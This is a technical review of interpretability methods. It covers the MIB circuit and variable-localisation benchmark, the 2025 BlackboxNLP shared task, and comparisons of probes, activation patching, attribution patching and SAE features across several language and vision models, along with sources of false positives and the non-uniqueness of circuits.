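MIB, by Mueller and colleagues, is the largest benchmark based on interventions. It uses four tasks: the Mary and John task, addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions in an easy and a hard set. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, each used only on tasks that suit it. A private test set makes it harder to tune a method to the questions.

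In the first of its two tracks, a method ranks the connections between components. The benchmark builds circuits of ten sizes from this ranking, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them. For each circuit, it replaces everything outside with activations from the counterfactual prompt and calculates

faithfulness = (*M*(circuit) − *M*(nothing)) / (*M*(full model) − *M*(nothing))

where *M* is the logit difference and "nothing" is the model with every component replaced. A circuit scores 1 if it has the same logit difference as the model. It can score above 1 by leaving out components that work against the right answer, such as the negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

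Researchers had used faithfulness both to find components that help with a task and to find every component that affects it. MIB has a separate score for each purpose. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and 0 is best. An invented example with only four sizes shows how they differ:

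| Ranking | Faithfulness with 0%, 10%, 50% and 100% of connections | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts helpful connections first | 0, 2, 2, 1 | 1.65 | 0.75 |
| Reproduces the model's behaviour | 0, 1, 1, 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Is useless until the circuit is complete | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

The first ranking has the best CPR, but its CMD is no better than the useless ranking's. The last row explains why random rankings in MIB had a CPR of 0.25 to 0.32 and a CMD of 0.68 to 0.75.

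Because the areas use circuit size on a linear scale, circuits with less than 10% of the connections determine only a tenth of each score. If a method's circuits fail completely with up to 2% of the connections and match the model with 5% or more, its CMD is about 0.035. Two methods with CMDs of 0.01 and 0.03 may therefore differ considerably in the size of the smallest working circuit they can find.

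### Why exact patching did not win

EAP-IG had the best average on both scores. Its CMD ranged from 0.00 on Llama's arithmetic to 0.22 on the hard science questions. The table shows CMD for three combinations of model and task. Its last column gives AUROC on a small transformer that Mueller and colleagues trained to implement a planted Mary and John circuit, following the *InterpBench* method.

| Method | GPT-2, Mary and John | Qwen, Mary and John | Qwen, multiple choice | Planted circuit (higher is better) |
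|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| Learned mask | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |

Exact edge patching measures what the attribution methods estimate, yet it beat them only on GPT-2. On Qwen it scored far below them, and on the planted circuit it did worse than random scores. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons. Patching every connection takes so long that they used fewer examples, which makes the measurements noisier. Patching also tests connections one at a time, whereas the benchmark removes many together. Connections that can substitute for each other can therefore all rank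 low, and a circuit that omits them all fails.

Other results support the second reason. Zero-Out measured each neuron's effect exactly, but Chang and colleagues found better groups of neurons with the learned masks. ACDC, which did well on the planted circuits in *InterpBench*, also patches connections exactly, but it tests each one after removing those it has already rejected.

Scoring connections one at a time can't be the whole explanation, because plain edge attribution patching does the same and had a CMD of 0.15 on Qwen, where exact patching had 0.49. The learned mask considers many connections together and still didn't come first. Exact patching was also run on fewer examples, which probably explains part of the gap on Qwen. The small sample is a weaker explanation for the planted circuit, where noise should push the AUROC towards 0.5 rather than to 0.28. But even random scores averaged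 0.44 there over three runs, so a single low figure doesn't show much. Running exact patching on as many examples as the other methods would help separate the two explanations.

Methods that rank neurons instead of connections did badly throughout, with CMDs of 0.38 on GPT-2 and 0.33 on Qwen for attribution patching on the Mary and John task. This is partly because MIB counts all of an included component's outgoing connections against the size limit, even if the task needs only one of them.

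### Finding a variable within a vector

MIB's second track tests methods for finding a variable inside an activation vector. The variables include the position of the right option and the letter to output in multiple-choice questions, the carry in addition, and the country, continent and language of a city. The score is usually interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that have the predicted effect.

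Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains its own directions to make these swaps work. The other methods start from a ready-made set of coordinates and learn only which ones to swap. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets.

| What is swapped | Option's position, Gemma 2 | City's continent, Gemma 2 | Carry, Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 77 (93) | 75 (85) | 54 (65) |
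| Raw coordinates of the vector | 63 (84) | 66 (71) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 52 (81) | 63 (70) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 51 (65) | 64 (72) | 38 (55) |
| The whole vector | 44 (77) | 48 (62) | 35 (45) |

DAS had the highest average in most cases, but not always the highest score at a single layer. When the methods were locating the letter to output in Gemma 2 on science questions, swapping the whole vector reached 100% at the best layer, compared with 94% for DAS. Presumably the vector at that layer and position carries little else that affects the answer, so DAS has little to separate from the letter.

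SAE features generally did no better than the raw coordinates, and often did worse. This is a fairer comparison than the one with DAS, because the same training procedure chose which features and which coordinates to swap. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage because they don't reproduce the vector exactly, and MIB left the unexplained remainder unchanged during the swap. If part of the variable was in that remainder, swapping features could not have moved that part. The result also covers only the public SAEs for two models, and only variables that the researchers named in advance. SAEs may still be useful for finding variables that nobody has thought of.

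No method did well on the carry variable. About three quarters of the prompt pairs require a new answer, so a swap that did nothing would score roughly 25%. On Gemma 2, every method averaged between 29% and 33%. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models, if they have a carry variable at all, may represent it non-linearly.

### The 2025 shared task

The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, four teams entered ten methods, eight of them for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three kinds of edge attribution patching and a learned mask. This raised the best CPR on the Mary and John task from 2.30 to 2.43 in GPT-2 and from 1.63 to 1.88 in Qwen.

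Another team noticed that some connections help on certain examples and hurt on others. They recalculated the scores on many random resamples of the training examples and dropped the connections whose scores kept changing sign. Their CMDs were at or near the best on most tasks, but on multiple-choice questions with Llama they had 0.45, worse than the 0.09 from plain edge attribution patching. The organisers found no clear winner, since the best method depended on the measure.

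A third team's method, which intervenes on whole paths from input to output, had a CMD of 0.02 on GPT-2 and 0.57 on Qwen, similar to exact edge patching. These two results suggest that success with GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task is a poor predictor of success elsewhere.

In the second track, one team added non-linear steps to DAS. Average accuracy on Llama rose from 75% to 84% for a city's continent and from 58% to 70% for its country. Only one version was tested on the carry variable, and it scored 53%, no better than ordinary DAS. The usual objection to non-linear maps is weaker here because the more powerful of the team's two versions used its extra network only during training. The organisers still want further checks before concluding that the model uses these variables.

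### Does the test favour methods like itself?

MIB scores circuits by swapping in counterfactual activations, and the methods that do best on it estimate the effects of such swaps. If every benchmark worked this way, a high score might mean only that a method resembles the test. Boglioni and colleagues similarly object to using one attribution method's output as the true location, because that measures agreement with the method rather than accuracy.

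The planted circuit in MIB gives some support to this worry. Edge attribution patching can estimate the effect of swapping in a counterfactual value or of replacing a value with an average. The counterfactual version did better on GPT-2, with a CMD of 0.03 against 0.29, but the averaging version did better on the planted circuit, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.73. Mueller and colleagues had expected the GPT-2 result, since the counterfactual version matches the way MIB tests circuits.

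Information flow routes score a connection by how closely the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without intervening on the model. The method matched EAP-IG on inputs at finding the planted circuit, with an AUROC of 0.71 for both. But on the Mary and John task in Llama, its CMD was 0.83, worse than random, while EAP-IG's was 0.01. Either the method works on a tiny model and fails on a large one, or the intervention test understates how well it works.

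Exact edge patching resembles the test but did not come first, so resemblance alone isn't enough to win. Chang and colleagues' results are also reassuring. Their learned masks resemble the test that switches off groups of neurons, so one would expect them to do well on it, but they also did best at finding the planted neurons, where the score is the share found.

Planted circuits aren't a fully independent check either. *InterpBench* trains a model by swapping activations, so it defines the true circuit by the same kind of intervention. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros instead, components outside the circuit also affected the output. They point out that zero ablation is unreliable, but the result may also mean that the planted circuits aren't entirely correct. The comparison within MIB also uses only one planted model, with six layers, so a gap of 0.05 in AUROC may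 not mean much.

The circularity is harder to dismiss when the intervention is steering, or pushing an activation in some direction to change what the model writes. In *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) used steering to compare the logit lens, the tuned lens, SAEs and linear probes. They strengthened a concept such as "coffee" or "yoga" in four models and checked whether the word appeared in the text. The two lenses generally succeeded with the smallest edits. The probes needed much larger edits, although they had classified every test sentence correctly.

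That is further evidence that an accurate probe needn't identify a direction the model uses. It is weaker evidence for the lenses, because the logit lens direction for "coffee" is chosen to raise the score of the token "coffee". The lens couldn't make a model write in French, because no single token corresponds to writing in French. Bhalla and colleagues also found that the lenses' edits were almost at right angles to those of the SAEs, even when both worked. They suggest that the lenses pick up what the model is about to write, while probes and SAEs tend to pick up what it has already read. If so, the test mainly measured which methods find directions for writing a word.

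We have most reason to trust a method that does well on both kinds of benchmark. In MIB, that method is the version of EAP-IG that blends activations layer by layer. It had the highest AUROC on the planted circuit and the lowest or nearly the lowest CMD on most tasks. But it did worse than plain edge attribution patching on the science questions with Llama, where its CMDs were 0.30 and 0.37, compared with 0.11 and 0.18.

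## What different methods say about the same model

A benchmark can rank two methods without showing whether they identify the same parts of a model. To find out, researchers have to run both on one model and compare the results. The results often differ, and in some of those cases both methods are right.

### A vision transformer that counts

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) compares linear probes with activation patching in a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. An extra token, CLS, gathers information from the patches, and the final classifier uses it to predict the answer. Huang and Chang trained a 12-layer model to count between 1 and 10 black squares and rectangles, until it made no mistakes on training or test images.

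Their basic patching experiment used an image of two objects, A and B, and a copy with B removed. They swapped one token's activation between the two images at one layer and checked whether the model answered 1 or 2. They also trained probes to read the count from object tokens and from the CLS token.

| Token | Layers where swapping it changes the answer | Layers where a probe is over 90% accurate |
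|---|---|---|
| Object B, missing from one image | Early | Final |
| Object A, present in both images | Middle | Final |
| CLS | Final | Middle and final |

The result for A is surprising because swapping A's activation neither adds nor removes an object. Replacing A's middle-layer activation in the one-object image with the one from the two-object image made the model count two objects, and the reverse swap lowered its answer from 2 to 1. A's token must by then have carried information about the rest of the image, although probes could not yet read the count from it reliably. In the final layers, the probes could read the count, but swapping the token no longer had any effect.

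Huang and Chang saw this pattern in 20 pairs of images. With more objects, the swap moved the answer only part of the way. In one pair, the first image had three objects and its altered copy had only the rectangle. Patching the rectangle's activation from the first image into the second raised the answer from 1 to 2 in two of the middle layers, but never to 3.

This partial transfer suggests why the probes did badly in the middle layers. A probe had to identify the exact count out of ten, whereas a patch only had to change the model's output from 1 to 2. A rough signal, such as "there are other objects", could be enough for the patch but not for the probe. The probes also had only about 750 training images for activations with 768 coordinates, which was enough for CLS but may have been too few to find a fainter signal.

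The final layers are easier to explain. Information in an object token can affect the answer only if a later attention head moves it to CLS, and few heads remain near the end of the model. In the middle layers, CLS already contains the count, but later heads are probably still adding information from the object tokens, which would undo the effect of a swap. Huang and Chang give a similar account and call it preliminary.

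### A truth probe in Gemma 2

Tiwari and colleagues compared a probe with gradients, then used ablation to judge between them. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual statements incorrectly with "True" or "False". Their probe was a published direction in the residual stream that separates true statements from false ones, and at layer 20 it did so almost perfectly (0.98, where guessing scores 0.5). They split the activations at that layer into 16,384 SAE features and ranked the features in two ways:

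probe score = |probe direction · feature's direction|

gradient score = average of |∂(score of "True" − score of "False") / ∂(feature's activation)|

The two lists shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, far more than the 0.02 and 2.4 expected by chance. Almost 90% of the entries in each comparison still differed.

Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the residual stream and counted how many answers flipped. Removing 16 features near the top of both lists flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing features that only the probe ranked highly flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. The groups were the same size, and the model always still answered "True" or "False", so the flips weren't a sign of general breakdown. The gap was narrower on statements they hadn't used for the ranking, where removing shared features flipped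 12.2% of answers and removing probe-only ones flipped 8.5%.

A second comparison used 16 features in every group:

| How the features were chosen | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Probe direction and activation | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Probe direction only | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Gradient only | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| At random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

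The 16 features in the first row come from a mask trained to find the features that contribute most to the probe's reading. A feature's contribution depends on how strongly it fires as well as on its direction. Removing these features flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction (18.1%), so the probe had found a direction that the model uses. The mistake was to rank features by direction alone, which can put a feature at the top even if it hardly ever fires. The gradient score also leaves out activation, and the comparison had no version that included it, so the results may understate how well gradients work.

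The features that both lists ranked highly don't seem to control honesty. In a run of 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, so they mainly push the model towards saying "True". The evidence comes from only one layer of one model. The procedure failed on a second probe, which was for detecting cheating in code written by Qwen3 8B, because the SAE preserved only 26% of the signal that the probe reads.

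### Two circuit methods on six tasks

Li and Subramani ran EAP-IG and RelP, which both estimate the effects of activation patching, on five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, the Mary and John task, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They defined a task's circuit as the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of 1,000 examples, and compared circuits by

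overlap = components in both circuits / components in either circuit

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. For the same task, EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and MLP blocks had an average overlap of 0.23. Two circuits of 24 components each have this overlap if they share 9 components out of 39 distinct ones. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56, or about 17 shared components out of 24.

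Li and Subramani also set each circuit's activations to zero on 200 new examples per task. They calculated two scores:

necessity = (accuracy without a random control set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

specificity gap = drop from removing the task's own circuit − average drop from removing the other tasks' circuits

The control set came from outside the circuit and was meant to have the same number of heads and MLP blocks as the circuit. In the table, consistency is the share of one example's circuit that recurs in at least half of the examples.

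| Circuit | Consistency | Necessity | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and blocks were consistent but not specific to a task. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit did about as much damage as removing the task's own. Neuron circuits showed the opposite pattern. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros led to the same conclusions.

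MLP blocks explain much of the overlap between tasks. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks and 208 heads, so the top 10% is about 24 components, and most of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. If two circuits each include 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, whatever the tasks are. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, of which 14 were MLP blocks and three were heads. One of those heads mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general-purpose role.

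The MLP blocks also weaken the random control, because EAP-IG's circuit for addition in Llama 3.2 3B includes all 28 of them and leaves none for the control set. Removing random heads is a much milder intervention than removing the circuit, so EAP-IG's necessity score of 0.56 is probably too high. The specificity gap doesn't have this problem because it compares circuits with each other.

Some tasks didn't fit this pattern. The addition circuit included heads and blocks that it didn't share with other tasks, and removing them lowered accuracy by 95% on addition and 25% on other tasks. On the Mary and John task, removing the neuron circuit didn't change accuracy at all. A test with SAE features in Gemma 2 2B suggests why. Removing the 256 features that recurred across examples had no effect on accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the right name more than 100,000 times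 less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between examples.

### Four sources of error

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found activity related to the people's emotions, because it didn't correct for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability research has similar false positives, and distinguishes four ways in which a result can go wrong:

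- Estimation error means that other prompts, random seeds or settings would have given a different result.
- A poor fit means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind describes the model badly. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that circuits depend on token position, and that searches which ignore position include wrong connections and miss right ones. Li and Subramani added scores across positions, so their circuits may have this problem.
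- Several incompatible explanations can fit equally well. Tiwari and colleagues trained truth probes with different penalties on large weights. Accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed almost completely, with an overlap of 0.07 between the two extremes.
- The measure may not match the claim, as when someone reports that a property is decodable as evidence that the model computes it.

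A comparison with randomised networks can expose the last of these errors. *Dead Salmons* trained probes on BERT and on 100 copies of it with random weights. At every layer, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but those on the trained model did not do significantly better than those on the random copies at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own vector, so the average over a sentence depends on which words it contains, and a probe can use a word like "awful" to recognise a negative review.

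For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat copies of the model with random weights. The other layers also contain this information, but much of it comes from the words themselves, and the test measures what the trained network adds.

The type of randomisation determines what the test can show. In a third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names in Pythia-160M. This time the random copies kept the trained word vectors, which alone explained about 45% of the variation. Random layers lowered this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly above 45%. The trained layers added some geographical information, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest. Researchers using the same kind of control have found saliency maps that look sensible with random weights, and non-linear maps that align untrained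 models with an algorithm.

### Rival circuits

A random control doesn't help when several explanations fit a trained model. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studied networks small enough that every circuit could be checked. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Eighty-five of its subnetworks did the task perfectly on their own. They had an average of 536 consistent interpretations each, in which every neuron acts as a logic gate.

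Starting from an algorithm gave no unique answer either. The paper tested two algorithms for "exclusive or" and found 159 ways to match them to groups of neurons with an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, including matches for both algorithms.

Larger networks had more circuit interpretations. When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. These networks are tiny, and nobody can run a full search on a language model, but *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found small, faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in large language models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) calls it "strong non-uniqueness" when two such circuits share few connections.

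More interventions can sometimes distinguish between circuits that reproduce the same behaviour. *Dead Salmons* gives an example in which components A and B each copy the same input, 0 or 1, and the model outputs 1 if either copy is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the model's behaviour, and so does one with only B or one with both. Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't settle the matter, because the first two are the same size. But if the input is 0 and A is set to 1, the model outputs 1, while the circuit with only B outputs 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains. In a large model, where self-repair adds further redundancy, it is hard to know in advance which interventions will separate the candidates.

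### Different questions and wrong answers

When two methods seem to disagree, their results may both be true. In the counting model, for example, the probe showed that the count was present in the final-layer object tokens, and patching showed that the model no longer used it there. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) likewise separates evidence of association, such as probe accuracy, from evidence about the effects of an intervention.

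The middle-layer tokens are a different case. Swapping object A's activation changed the answer, so the activation must have carried some information related to the count. The probe's accuracy correctly measures how well that probe could read the exact count, but it would be wrong to conclude from the weak result that the information was absent.

A similar mismatch appears in BAGEL, a model that both interprets and generates images. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looked for the directions BAGEL uses to reason about space in text-only problems. Weakening a direction associated with image generation lowered accuracy on spatial problems by 16.8 points more than on logic problems. Probes could also read spatial information from the pathway for interpreting images, but removing directions there did broad damage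 rather than harming spatial reasoning specifically, so it remains unclear whether the model uses that information.

Tiwari and colleagues rank features in two ways, by how closely they align with the probe's direction and by how sensitive the output is to them. Both rankings are valid for those narrow questions, but neither is a good list of the features that most affect the model's answers, since ablating the top 16 from either flipped only about 6% of answers.

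Some disagreements between methods mean that one of them is wrong. Attribution patching, for example, is meant to estimate the result of activation patching, so any difference between the two is an error in the estimate. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared them in π0.5, a model that controls robots, and found a correlation of only 0.089 between the estimated and measured effects. Leaving out one type of prompt change raised the rank correlation to 0.25, but the sizes of the estimates were still unrelated to the measured effects.

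EAP-IG and RelP look like another such case, but they don't estimate exactly the same thing. Li and Subramani's version of RelP holds attention weights fixed, so it leaves out any effect a component has by changing a later head's attention, as the S-inhibition heads do on the Mary and John task. It also computes its gradient at the counterfactual prompt, whereas EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the two prompts. These differences could explain part of the low overlap, and the rest must be error in at least one of the methods. RelP's low necessity score is evidence against its circuits of heads and blocks, although the flawed control makes EAP-IG look better than it should. Patching each of the 234 heads and blocks in Gemma 2 2B would take only 234 forward passes per prompt and would show which method's ranking is closer to the measured effects.

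Rival circuits fall between the two groups. Two methods can find different circuits that are each sufficient for the same task, and both results are then correct. It would be wrong to conclude from either result that its circuit is the only sufficient one.

### Where methods agree

Two methods can identify different components and still support the same general conclusion. Li and Subramani found different circuits with EAP-IG and RelP, but with both methods neuron circuits were more specific and less consistent than circuits of heads and blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, the correlation between the two methods' results was 0.92 for consistency and 0.87 for the specificity gap. Their conclusion about how unit size affects specificity and consistency is therefore more secure than any particular circuit they found.

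Agreement between two tests is weaker evidence when they share most of their steps. Sun and colleagues intervened in Llama 3.1 8B and scored the effects both by how closely the residual stream matched the direction for an instruction and by how much the model's output probabilities changed. Both measures identified the same heads and neurons on the capital-letters task, so the choice of measure mattered little, but any flaw in the intervention would have affected both.

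*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) has the same limitation. It studied function vectors, which researchers extract from a model's activations on examples of a task and add to its activations on other prompts to make it perform that task. Adding the vectors worked best at the layers where patching had the largest effect, but both tests used the same vectors. The logit lens often couldn't decode the vectors, but it also misses other signals that act only through later components.

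Tiwari and colleagues provide a better example of useful agreement, because they made the two rankings from different information and then tested them with ablation. Ablating features that ranked highly on both lists flipped about twice as many answers as ablating the top features from either list alone. The features that ranked highly on both lists also made up less of the residual stream (5.7% of its length) than the features most aligned with the probe (13.9%), so the larger effect didn't come from removing more of the activation.
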